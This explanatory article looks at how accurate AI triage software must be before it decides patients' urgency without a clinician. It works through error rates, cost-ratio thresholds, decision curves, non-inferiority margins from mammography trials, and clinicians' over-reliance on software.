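# How accurate must an AI system be before it can triage patients without a human?

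## Triage, its two kinds of error, and what it means to remove the human

Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care. It determines who sees a doctor first, who can wait and who can go home, and health services depend on it wherever more people ask for help than staff can see at once. Nurses, doctors and trained call handlers do most triage, often prompted by software. Hospitals, companies and regulators now ask whether software could make some of these decisions without a clinician checking them, and how accurate it must be before this should be allowed.

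### What a triage decision looks like

Nurses in 94% of American emergency departments sort new arrivals with the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The nurse works through up to four questions. A patient who needs a lifesaving intervention at once, such as help with breathing, gets level 1. A patient who is likely to deteriorate, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress gets level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take, such as blood tests, scans or a drip. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. Abnormal vital signs, such as a racing pulse or low blood oxygen, can then move the patient to a more urgent level.

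Screening programmes sort people who have no symptoms, and the decision is yes or no. England's bowel cancer programme posts a home test kit every two years to people aged 50 to 74. A laboratory measures the blood in the stool sample, and anyone above a fixed cutoff is invited for further tests, usually a colonoscopy. In January 2026 the health service announced that it would lower the cutoff from 120 micrograms of blood per gram to 80. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) estimates that this will find about 600 more cancers early each year and require 35% more colonoscopies, with 3 in 100 participants going on to further tests, up from 2 in 100. With the same kit, changing the cutoff alters both how many cancers the programme misses and how many healthy people have a colonoscopy. The lower cutoff also requires more staff. The UK National Screening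 Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) dates the recommendation for a more sensitive threshold to 2018, and the rollout will run until March 2028 so that centres can recruit.

In phone triage, nobody sees the patient. NHS 111, England's urgent-care line, received nearly 20 million calls in 2024–25 (NHS England, 2025). Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* that a call handler with no medical training asks questions set by a computer program. For about half of callers, a clinician, usually a nurse, then rings back and triages them again. Of the final outcomes in 2024–25, 12% were an ambulance, 44% were advice to contact a family doctor or similar service, and 8% were self-care at home. A caller told that home care is enough has to notice any change alone, whereas a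 patient whose urgency is rated too low in an emergency department has nurses nearby who may notice it.

### Who gets hurt

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are. In a yes-or-no decision it is a miss, and it hurts the patient. For example, a man whose heart attack is mistaken for indigestion waits for treatment that works best early. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* lists clot-dissolving drugs, antibiotics and asthma treatment among the treatments that crowding delays, and such delays endanger under-triaged patients most.

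Over-triage means rating a patient as more urgent than they are, which in a yes-or-no decision is a false alarm. It can harm that patient by leading to tests and treatments that carry their own risks, as Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*. Much of the remaining harm falls on patients further back in the queue. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* describes the effects as potentially "indirect, but equally harmful".

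False alarms in triage make queues longer, and long waits can kill patients. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), the British professional body, estimated that 15,860 excess deaths were linked to long emergency department waits in England in 2025. The calculation in RCEM's *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026) assumes one extra death for every 72 patients who spend eight to twelve hours in the department before admission. The college blames the waits on a shortage of free ward beds, so the figure is not a count of triage errors, but it gives some idea of the harm long queues do.

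The fuller a service is, therefore, the less over-triage it can tolerate. *What every intensivist should know about intensive care unit admission criteria* summarises American guidance, under which it is better to admit a few patients who may not need an intensive-care bed than to turn away some who do. The same article warns that a lot of over-triage does harm once demand overwhelms the unit. In disasters, the extreme case, the lightly injured quickly use up the resources that other casualties are waiting for if they are treated first, according to *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation*.

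### Counting the errors

Take an invented service that assesses 10,000 patients, of whom 200 are true emergencies. The share who are truly urgent is the prevalence, here 2%. Suppose its triage method produces these results:

| | Truly an emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escalated** | 180 (caught) | 980 (false alarms) | 1,160 |
| **Sent home** | 20 (missed) | 8,820 (correctly cleared) | 8,840 |
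| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Reading down the columns gives two measures of the method itself. Sensitivity is the share of emergencies it catches, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The other 10% is the miss rate. Specificity is the share of harmless cases it clears, here 8,820 of 9,800, also 90%, which leaves a false-alarm rate of 10%.

Each row shows how likely a decision is to be right, which is what a patient or nurse would want to know afterward. Of the 1,160 people escalated, 180 have emergencies, so the positive predictive value is about 16%. About five alarms in six are false, even though the method is right about nine harmless patients in ten, because harmless patients far outnumber emergencies. Of the 8,840 people sent home, 8,820 are fine, so the negative predictive value is 99.8%, with one missed emergency for every 442 people sent home.

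Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Here it is 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%.

A rule that sends everyone home would be right about all 9,800 harmless patients and wrong about all 200 emergencies. Its accuracy would be 98%, eight percentage points higher than the method that finds 180 of the 200 emergencies. Accuracy gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a needless blood test, so when emergencies are rare, the needless tests largely determine the score. One remedy is to weight each error by the harm it causes, which requires someone to say how large each harm is.

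Predictive values also change with the patients. Suppose the same method, still with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, is used in a department where 2,000 of 10,000 patients are emergencies. It catches 1,800 of them and raises 800 false alarms, so 69% of its alarms are real. But of the 7,400 people it sends home, 200 are emergencies, or one in 37. A hospital that adopted a low-risk clinic's safety figure without adjusting it would badly misjudge its own risk.

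### Deciding what counts as the truth

To sort patients into the table's columns, someone must know which of them were truly emergencies. The method for deciding this is called the reference standard, and it might be a biopsy, an expert panel, or a record of what happened to the patient afterwards. Errors can't be counted until someone has chosen a reference standard, and the count depends on which one they choose.

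A hospital's review of its trauma team shows how much the error rates depend on the way need is judged. *Evaluation of a trauma team activation protocol revision* looked at which injured patients had the full team waiting for them on arrival. Judged by the extent of injury, under-triage was 28% and over-triage was 74%. When the same triage decisions were judged by whether the patient went on to have an emergency procedure, under-triage was 15% and over-triage was 83%.

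Researchers often check phone triage decisions against later hospital visits, which are easy to count but hard to interpret. Sexton and colleagues checked whether callers attended an emergency department or were admitted to hospital within 24 hours. Some of those who did will have got worse after the nurse had judged their call correctly, and some will have gone in about an unrelated problem. The urgency rating they received on arrival isn't a reliable standard either, because it varies between departments and between the people who assign it.

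If a study treats a clinician's triage rating as the truth, every disagreement counts as the software's error. Clinicians make mistakes too, so some of those disagreements will be the clinician's errors, and the study could never show that the software was better than the clinician.

Definitions of "safe" differ as well. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found four real-world studies that met its criteria. Two judged the tool against a nurse's triage, one against a physician's, and one against the patient's use of care over the next 48 hours. One study counted advice as safe if it was more cautious than the nurse's, or less cautious in a way that seemed harmless. Another required an exact match with the physician. Differences in safety rates between such studies therefore partly reflect differences in definition.

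### Why remove the human at all

The usual reason for removing the human is a shortage of staff. Clinicians or clinical advisers assessed 7.8 million NHS 111 calls in 2024–25, about 21,500 a day, according to NHS England. Alamoudi and colleagues report that English general practices received 8.3 million online requests in October 2025, about three times the 2.7 million of two years earlier. Devin Mann, who directs digital health innovation at NYU Langone Health in New York, spoke of a "missing workforce" in MedCity News' *NYU Langone Health* in February 2026. He argued that guidelines call for far more dietary advice and follow-up than any hospital could staff, and that insurers barely pay for it.

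Mann's colleague Paul Testa also complained about delay. He said patients with high blood pressure can take six to nine months to reach their target because each small change of dose needs another contact with a clinician. Both men are enthusiasts who build such systems, and a shortage doesn't show whether the software is safe. But it does change the comparison, because for some patients the alternative to an unchecked decision is one that comes months late.

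### Degrees of removal

In the mildest form of automation, software gives a risk score or suggests an urgency level, and a clinician decides. The clinician's review is less of a safeguard than it sounds, because a suggestion can anchor the clinician to a wrong answer.

At the next level of automation, the software decides and a clinician checks each case afterwards, which is called a second read. The clinician can overrule the software, but the service still pays for a clinician's time on every patient. If the clinician cannot tell how the software reached its answer, the check may do little except make the clinician liable for the software's mistakes.

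Official labels do not exactly match these arrangements. The American Medical Association maintains the codes that American doctors use to report their services, and in May 2026 its editorial panel revised the definitions for AI. AMA's *CPT Appendix S* has three levels of "autonomous" software. At Level I, a physician must still accept or reject each recommendation. At Level II, the action goes ahead unless someone stops it, and the software must give them a reasonable opportunity to do so. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues until someone intervenes. A Level I product therefore counts as "autonomous" for coding even though a doctor makes every decision. A narrower definition is more useful, in which a decision is autonomous only if it takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case.

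Software can also decide some cases and pass on the rest. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, set out this arrangement in detail. Their scheme sends each case down one of three paths: the software alone, the clinician alone, or the clinician with the software's prediction in view. Earlier proposals had mostly let the software's own confidence choose the path. Jia and colleagues think that is too thin a basis. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and a confident finding of cancer still deserves a doctor because so much hangs on it. They would weigh six things:

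- the type of task, with image reading more suitable than intensive care, where patients change by the minute
- the clinical context, such as medical history, that the software cannot take in
- how critical the decision is
- the software's confidence, after a check that it matches how often the software is right
- the kinds of case that the software is known to get wrong
- the kinds of case that people are known to get wrong

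Their worked example is a program that reads biopsies from the large bowel. Slides that are out of focus or contain the wrong tissue go to a pathologist, and so do samples from transplant patients, who can have a rare disease that the program was not trained to recognise. If the program classifies a slide as normal with high confidence, and the doctor who took the sample also saw a normal bowel, the report could go out without a pathologist. If the doctor saw something abnormal, a pathologist reads the slide even when the program classifies it as normal with high confidence. A pathologist also reads every slide that the program classifies as abnormal.

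A program's coverage is the share of cases it decides without a human. Only about 30–40% of these biopsies are normal, so a program that signs off only normal biopsies cannot have coverage much above 40%. The saving in work would be smaller still, since Jia and colleagues note that clinicians already get through normal cases fastest. They also worry that pathologists who rarely see a normal slide in training may lose their sense of what normal looks like and start to over-diagnose.

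An error rate means little unless it is reported with coverage, the share of cases the software decides. Suppose the invented service has 10,000 patients, 200 of whom are emergencies. The software decides only the 4,000 cases with its highest confidence scores, and sends home four of the emergencies. That is one miss per 1,000 decisions, or 2% of all emergencies. Both figures are correct, and a vendor and a critic would probably quote different ones. Raising coverage from 40% to 80% would add harder cases, so the misses would probably more than double.

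Some designs first fix the coverage, meaning the share of cases accepted automatically, and then test whether it is safe. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), a language model rates whether the evidence from a consultation is enough to support a diagnosis, without seeing the diagnosis it proposed. The designers use a separate batch of cases to set the rating cutoff that gives the chosen coverage. The system may accept cases only if a cautious statistical estimate of its accuracy on accepted cases meets the clinical target. If a single rating fails that test, the system tries five runs and checks whether they agree. If that fails too, every case goes to a clinician.

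Whether any of this counts as autonomy is debatable. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), on AI that prescribes drugs, makes well-calibrated confidence a precondition for letting software act alone, and most of the prescribers in its survey would not permit autonomous prescribing without it. But the paper concludes that a system that abstains when unsure and opens its reasoning to audit looks more like closely supervised decision support. That seems right for the cases the system passes to a clinician. But no clinician has seen the patients it sends home, and supervising the other cases does not help them.

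With full automation, software decides every case (100% coverage) and cannot refer doubtful ones to a person. People may still monitor it. The AMA expects physicians to review how Level III software performs, typically over many interventions. Such a review can reveal that the software misses too many emergencies, but usually too late to help the patients whose emergencies it has already missed.

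## How the cost of an error sets the acceptable error rate

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes a general method for deciding how sure a doctor must be that a patient is ill before acting. The doctor can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once, and the method compares the expected harm from each choice. It applies just as well to a nurse or a program that must either escalate a patient or send them home.

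### The threshold probability

Call the chance that a patient has an emergency p. Sending the patient home does harm only if there is an emergency, so the harm to expect is p times the cost of a miss. Escalating does harm only if there is no emergency, so the harm to expect is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalating is the better choice when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

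Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so it is simplest to count all harm in false alarms. A false alarm then costs 1 and a miss costs k, the cost ratio. The condition becomes pk > 1 − p. Adding p to both sides gives p(1 + k) > 1, and dividing by 1 + k gives

p > 1 / (1 + k)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The threshold is then 1/5, so a patient should have the procedure only if their risk of cancer is above 20%.

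| One miss is as bad as | Escalate when the chance of an emergency is above |
|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% |
| 4 false alarms | 20% |
| 9 false alarms | 10% |
| 19 false alarms | 5% |
| 99 false alarms | 1% |
| 999 false alarms | 0.1% |

Accuracy counts a missed emergency and a false alarm as equally serious errors. A nurse who set out to maximise accuracy would therefore send home a patient with a 40% chance of a heart attack, because the patient is more likely not to be having one.

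*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the original definitions. The benefit of treatment is how much better a sick patient fares with it than without it, and the harm is how much worse a healthy patient fares with it than without it. Dividing the benefit by the harm gives k. The cost of a miss is therefore only the benefit that escalation would have brought. That benefit is large when a patient has a heart attack that doctors could have treated within the hour, and much smaller when the disease would have run the same course in hospital.

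The rule also works only if p is right. If software gives a patient a 0.5% risk when the true figure is 3%, it will send that patient home even with a well-chosen threshold of 1%. But Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that the probabilities only need to be accurate enough that patients scored above the threshold have a risk above it, and patients scored below it have a risk below it. Correct probabilities also don't guarantee that a program is useful. A program that gave every patient in the invented service a 2% risk would match the true prevalence but couldn't tell one patient from another.

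### Net benefit and decision curves

The threshold settles what to do with one patient. To judge a whole triage method, someone has to add up its results over many patients, and Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to do this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They started from the idea that the threshold at which a patient would opt for treatment reveals how that patient weighs the two errors. From it they derived a score called net benefit:

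net benefit = (emergencies caught ÷ patients) − (false alarms ÷ patients) ÷ k

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) compares calculating net benefit to calculating profit when costs are in euros and income is in dollars, with the cost ratio as the exchange rate. Net benefit is measured in cases caught, so a net benefit of 0.164 is worth as much as finding 164 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

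In their example, 100 men have raised levels of PSA, a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer, and 25 of them have a high-grade tumour. Taking a biopsy from every man would find all 25 tumours but put the other 75 men through a biopsy they didn't need. A new blood marker would select 72 men for biopsy, 22 of them with a high-grade tumour. This would spare 25 men a needless biopsy but leave three cancers undiagnosed for now.

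Whether that is a good trade depends on how many needless biopsies a urologist would accept to find one high-grade cancer. If the urologist would do at most ten biopsies to find one, nine of them needless, then k is 9. Biopsying everyone then scores 25 − 75/9, or 16.7 per 100 men, and using the marker scores slightly less, at 22 − 50/9, or 16.4. If the urologist would do 20 biopsies to find one cancer, the marker is worse by a wider margin, at 19.4 against 21.1. But if k is 4, the marker scores higher, at 9.5 against 6.25. The two strategies score the same when k is 25/3, or about 8, which corresponds to a threshold of about 11%.

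A decision curve plots these scores across a range of thresholds, with a line for each method and for the two defaults, treating everybody and treating nobody. The method or default with the highest line at a given threshold is the best choice for anyone with that threshold. If one method has the highest line across the whole range that reasonable people might hold, they don't have to agree on k. In an invented example from Vickers and colleagues, a statistical model has the highest line between thresholds of 5% and 20%, and a blood marker doesn't. Readers could not have worked this out from the marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33%.

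A tool can also do no better than the defaults. Vickers and colleagues cite a British comparison of two formulas for predicting heart disease, in which the long-established Framingham formula had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used cutoff. Doctors who used it at that cutoff would have done no better than by treating nobody. Sometimes a model ranks patients well but gives inaccurate probabilities. Millard (2025) suggests adding a line to the plot to show the net benefit the same model could reach with only its probabilities corrected.

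### Two systems and 10,000 patients

Suppose two companies offer triage software to the hypothetical service described earlier, with 10,000 patients and 200 emergencies. System A seldom raises a false alarm, while System B flags possible emergencies far more readily.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 98% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% |
| Missed emergencies | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 490 | 1,960 |
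| Accuracy | 94.9% | 80.4% |
| Harm-weighted error if k = 50 | 1,490 | 2,160 |
| Harm-weighted error if k = 100 | 2,490 | 2,360 |
| Harm-weighted error if k = 500 | 10,490 | 3,960 |

The harm-weighted error is the number of misses times k, plus the number of false alarms, where k is how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. System B makes 16 fewer misses than System A but 1,470 more false alarms, so it does less harm when k exceeds 1,470/16, or about 92. If a missed emergency is as bad as 500 needless assessments, System A does more than twice the harm of System B, although its accuracy is over 14 percentage points higher.

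The default of sending everyone home causes 200 misses and no false alarms, and beats System A only if k is below about 2.7. The other default, escalating everyone, causes 9,800 false alarms and no misses, and beats System B only if k is above 1,960. So of the four options, System A is best when k is between about 2.7 and 92, and System B is best when k is between 92 and 1,960.

These limits would be different in another service. In a department where 2,000 of the 10,000 patients are emergencies, System A would miss 200 and raise 400 false alarms, while System B would miss 40 and raise 1,600. System B would then do less harm whenever k exceeded 7.5 (1,200 extra false alarms divided by 160 fewer missed emergencies). Such a department should therefore choose System B at almost any plausible k, while a low-risk phone line might reasonably choose System A.

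### When software may replace a person

The same sum can compare software with the person it would replace. Let π be the prevalence. The harm from misses, per patient assessed, is πk times the miss rate, because only a share π of patients have an emergency to miss. The harm from false alarms is (1 − π) times the false-alarm rate. Human triage also takes up staff time and makes patients wait. Let s be what the software would save per patient in delay and labour, counted in false alarms like everything else. The software does no more harm than the human when

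πk × AI miss rate + (1 − π) × AI false-alarm rate ≤ πk × human miss rate + (1 − π) × human false-alarm rate + s

Dividing by πk and rearranging gives the highest miss rate the software may have:

AI miss rate ≤ human miss rate + [(1 − π)(human false-alarm rate − AI false-alarm rate) + s] / (πk)

Suppose that nurses in the invented service miss 10% of emergencies and wrongly escalate 10% of harmless cases, while software would wrongly escalate 8%. Suppose also that s is 0.05, so that handling 20 patients without a nurse saves as much as avoiding one false alarm. The bracket comes to about 0.07. If k is 100, the software may miss up to 13.5% of emergencies, or about 27 for every 20 the nurses miss, and still do no more harm in total than the nurses. The limit falls to 10.3% if k is 1,000 and rises to 45% if k is 10.

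So the larger k is, the closer the limit comes to the human miss rate. Someone who thinks a missed emergency is vastly worse than a false alarm can skip most of the arithmetic and require that the software miss emergencies no more often than people do, though this still requires a good measurement of how often people miss them.

The more false alarms the software raises, the fewer emergencies it can miss. If it wrongly escalated 20% of harmless cases, twice the nurses' rate, it could miss at most 7.6% of emergencies when k is 100. When k is 10, even software that caught every emergency would do more harm than the nurses, because its false alarms would outweigh the misses it prevented and the time it saved.

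Every rate in the condition must apply to the cases that the software would decide. If the software takes only the easy 40%, the relevant miss rate for nurses is their rate on those cases, which is probably lower than their overall rate. The saving s also depends on how the software is used. A second read by a clinician uses up most of the labour saved. The saving could be large where patients would otherwise get a decision months late, as with the blood-pressure patients in New York.

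### Software that is better on both errors

Nobody has to choose a value for k if the software's miss rate and false-alarm rate are both no higher than the human's and it takes no more time and labour. The software then does no more harm than the human, whatever the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm, so people who disagree about how bad a missed emergency is could all accept it.

Using a single k can still fail, because it treats all misses as equally bad. Suppose nurses miss 20 emergencies, of which 19 are infections that bring the patient back the next day and one is a stroke. Software misses only 15, but five of them are strokes. If a missed infection is as bad as 50 false alarms and a missed stroke is as bad as 1,000, the nurses' misses are as bad as 1,950 false alarms and the software's are as bad as 5,500. The software does nearly three times as much harm despite missing fewer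 emergencies. Similarly, if two readers of chest X-rays have equal sensitivity, one who overlooks tumours could do more harm than one who overlooks minor changes.

This risk matters with software because it can fail on cases a person finds obvious. A health service can guard against it by setting a separate k for each dangerous condition, or at least by counting misses by severity before comparing totals.

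### Where the cost ratio comes from

Outcome data are the most objective source. If researchers know how often untreated patients come to harm, how much of that harm treatment prevents and how often treatment itself does harm, they can calculate the threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the formula:

threshold = harm of treatment ÷ (share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents × risk of a bad outcome if untreated)

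A hypothetical disease kills 20% of untreated patients. Treatment halves the deaths from the disease but kills 1% of everyone who receives it. The threshold is 0.01/(0.5 × 0.2), or 10%, so k is 9. This calculation doesn't require an opinion about the value of a life, because both harms are deaths. It would require an opinion if the two harms differed. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a number for how bad the patient considers it relative to the harm of the disease. A patient who thinks dying from the treatment is twice as bad as dying from the disease would have a threshold of 20% and a k of 4.

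Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against confusing the chance of having a disease with the chance of the event that treatment should prevent, which designers of triage software could easily do. Some diseases are defined by that event, such as a new blood clot in someone who has had one before, so a program may predict the event rather than an underlying disease that may or may not lead to it. The invented disease above kills a fifth of untreated patients, so a 10% chance of having it means a 2% chance of dying from it. The right threshold is therefore 10% for a program that predicts the disease and 2% for one that predicts death. A hospital that applied the 10% threshold to predictions of death would send home patients with a 5% or 8% risk of dying.

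Economists compare different kinds of harm, such as a death and a day of needless tests, by converting them to quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices* describes the basic step, which is to adjust life expectancy for the good and bad effects of treatment on quality of life. Suppose the average patient loses half a year of healthy life to a missed emergency and half a day to a false alarm. Then k is 365, and the invented service should choose System B. But suppose each false alarm also makes other patients wait, and together they lose another day and a half of healthy life. The total loss from a false alarm is now two days, and k falls to about 91, just low enough to favour System A.

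Researchers can also ask people, and Vickers and colleagues recommend asking a doctor how many patients they would biopsy to find one cancer, which is easier to answer than a question about relative harm. Their imagined urologist would do at most ten biopsies per cancer found, a threshold of 10%, but knows colleagues who would biopsy at a 6% or 7% risk. The urologist rules out any threshold below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Some older patients might decline a biopsy until their risk reached 15%, but few would refuse at 20%. Thresholds from 5% to 20% correspond to values of k from 19 to 4.

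Patients can be asked the same question. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower risk, considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as a needless biopsy. His answer reflects his own fears and circumstances, which no outcome study records. But few people have a firm sense of the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% risk, and the threshold in emergency triage will often lie in that range. Asking for numbers needed ("how many people would you call in to find one heart attack?") helps somewhat. Another way to set the threshold is to work backwards from the miss rates that doctors already accept for injuries and chest pain.

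### Objections to putting a price on errors

According to *Decision curve analysis revisited*, the ratio "is typically subjective" and varies among clinicians and among patients. Vickers and colleagues reply that a range of reasonable values is enough, and that a decision curve then shows whether the choice of method depends on where in that range a person's value falls. This is a good answer for a biopsy, where the doctor can still ask the patient, but a weaker one for autonomous triage. A triage program has to apply some threshold to everyone who calls, including people who would have chosen a different one, and it may never ask them.

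A false alarm also does more harm when the department is crowded. If k can fall by three-quarters between a quiet morning and a full night, as in the QALY example, no fixed threshold is right for both. Software could in principle use a lower threshold when the department is quiet and a higher one when it is full. It would then send some patients home at night whom it would have kept in the morning with the same symptoms. Triage staff probably drift in this way already, though they don't have to write the rule down.

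The total also combines effects on different people. The labour saved helps the health service and patients further back in the queue, while a miss harms one patient who may have gained nothing from the saving. Under the replacement condition, this exchange counts as fair as long as the total is acceptable. Someone who disagrees can also set a fixed limit on misses, which the software must meet however much time it saves.

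Some people refuse to weigh a death against other harms, and putting the comparison in money makes them more uncomfortable. MSD Manuals' *Economic Analyses in Clinical Decision Making* notes that cost-benefit analysis depends on assumptions about the dollar value of prolonged life. But k doesn't have to involve money, and refusing to set it doesn't avoid the trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms. If a missed emergency counts as infinitely bad, the threshold falls to zero and every patient is classed as an emergency. In the invented service, this would catch four more emergencies than System B and raise 7,840 more false alarms. Suppose that one in 20 of those false alarms pushed another patient into a wait of eight to twelve hours for a bed. At the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's ratio of one extra death for every 72 such patients, those waits would cause about five deaths,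 compared with the four extra emergencies caught.

Any threshold a service uses implies a weighting of missed cases against false alarms, even if nobody calculated it. A committee that chooses System A over System B accepts 16 more missed emergencies to avoid 1,470 false alarms, so it treats one missed emergency as less bad than 92 false alarms (k below 92). Similarly, when England's bowel cancer programme decided to lower its cutoff to 80 micrograms, it accepted more colonoscopies in return for earlier diagnoses, but it declined to go lower and accept still more colonoscopies for the same benefit.

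The tradeoff implied by a threshold, k, may not reflect anyone's considered view. A clinic with too few staff may choose the threshold that produces as many referrals as it can handle, so k reflects its budget more than its values. That seems a reason to calculate k and publish it, so that patients can object if they disagree.

### The non-inferiority margin as a price

Clinical trials often include a trade-off of this kind. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one, usually because the new one is cheaper or easier. Before the trial starts, the investigators set a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse the new method may be and still be accepted. This margin is the term added to the human miss rate in the replacement condition. If the two methods raise equally many false alarms, the margin should equal the saving per patient divided by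 the product of the prevalence and the cost ratio, or s/(πk). A wide margin therefore means that the investigators value the saving highly or give relatively little weight to a miss.

A Swedish trial called MASAI applied this to breast cancer screening. In standard practice, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the trial's alternative in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image. The radiologists had instructions to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

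The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last one. They are a reasonable measure of harmful misses, since they tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The investigators set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than with standard reading, "considering the interplay of screen-reading workload and the number of interval cancers". For an earlier safety check, they required screening with AI support to detect more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It detected 6.1, against 5.1 with standard reading, so the trial continued.

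In explaining their 20% margin, Lång and colleagues don't say how many saved readings would justify one more interval cancer, but the trial's results allow a rough calculation. At the safety check, radiologists had done 46,345 readings for about 40,000 women with AI support and 83,231 for as many women without it. AI support therefore saved 44% of readings, or about 920 per 1,000 women. With standard reading, there were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the margin allowed up to 0.35 more. At its limit, then, the margin allowed one additional interval cancer for about every 2,600 readings saved. Someone might think that trade fair in a country short of radiologists, or far too lenient, but the 20% figure alone gives little basis for judging it.

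*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of 105,915 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval was below the non-inferiority margin of 1.2, so the trial showed that AI support was non-inferior, but not that it reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, accordingly describes the 12% reduction as non-significant.

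With a margin of 10%, the trial would have failed on the same data, because 1.18 is above 1.1. A stricter margin would also have required many more women, because interval cancers are so rare that each group of about 53,000 had fewer than 100. Margins can also compound. If a screening programme changed its method twice, and each new method led to 20% more interval cancers than the last, it would end up with 44% more.

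On the other measures, AI-supported reading came close to the case that needs no k, because its sensitivity was higher (80.5% against 73.8% without AI) and its specificity was the same (98.5%). Among the cancers that screening missed, Gommers and colleagues found fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI-supported group (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread locally (38 against 48). So there was no sign that AI support raised sensitivity by finding more small cancers while missing more dangerous ones.

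But a human still read every scan. The software decided whether a mammogram got one reader or two, and it could not clear anyone by itself. The trial is strong evidence for removing the second radiologist from most examinations, but it provides little evidence about removing the first. A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD came closer to testing that by having software and radiologists assess the same examinations. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the software alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04, which met the study's margin for non-inferiority. This result compares cancers detected at screening, so it does not show how many interval cancers would follow if no radiologist read the scans.

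### When the remaining human defers to the software

The single radiologist in MASAI could see the software's risk score before deciding. A radiologist who trusts a low score may look less carefully, which would make the human check less effective than it appears. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how accurate software must be when its users trust it too much.

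The main formula is short:

error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

In the simulation, a nurse is more likely to follow the software's advice when the software is more accurate, the task is harder or the nurse is less experienced. A novice on a complex task follows the software about 94% of the time when it is 90% accurate. To keep the error rate below 10%, the software must be at least 89% accurate for a novice on a complex task, and at least 81% accurate for a nurse with ten years' experience on a simple task. If the error rate only has to stay below 20%, those minimums fall to 78% and 54%.

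If the software acted alone, reliance would be 100%, and it would need 90% accuracy to keep errors below 10%. Having a novice nurse check its advice lowers the requirement by only one percentage point. This basic version of the model overstates the benefit of this check, since it assumes that a nurse who overrules the software is always right.

Tajima also ran a version in which nurses who overrule the software can be wrong. This changed little for novices on complex tasks, because they so rarely overrule it. For experienced nurses on simple tasks, no level of AI accuracy could meet the 10% target if the nurses' own judgement was right 70% of the time or less, because they would sometimes reject correct advice. When nurses were good at catching wrong advice, the required AI accuracy fell a lot. For novices on complex tasks with the 20% target, it fell from 78% to 52% when they let through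 half as many of the software's errors.

The exact thresholds deserve little weight. Tajima estimated how reliance changes with accuracy from three experiments with 3,502 online workers, none recruited as nurses. The workers used software to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and difficulty. Tajima presents the thresholds as illustrative and puts more trust in their order, in which novices doing hard tasks need the best software. The paper's estimate that general-purpose language models are 50–70% accurate on complex clinical tasks comes from studies published in 2024, so it is a poor guide to current models.

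More seriously, the simulation counts a missed emergency and a false alarm as equal errors. Its targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% are round numbers chosen to cover a plausible range. The rule that sends everyone home is 98% accurate in the invented service, so it would meet even the 5% target for novice nurses on complex tasks.

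## Emergency department nurses: how accurate human triage is

Applying the replacement condition requires the miss rate and false-alarm rate of human triage. For emergency departments, the largest body of evidence is on nurses who use the five-level Emergency Severity Index.

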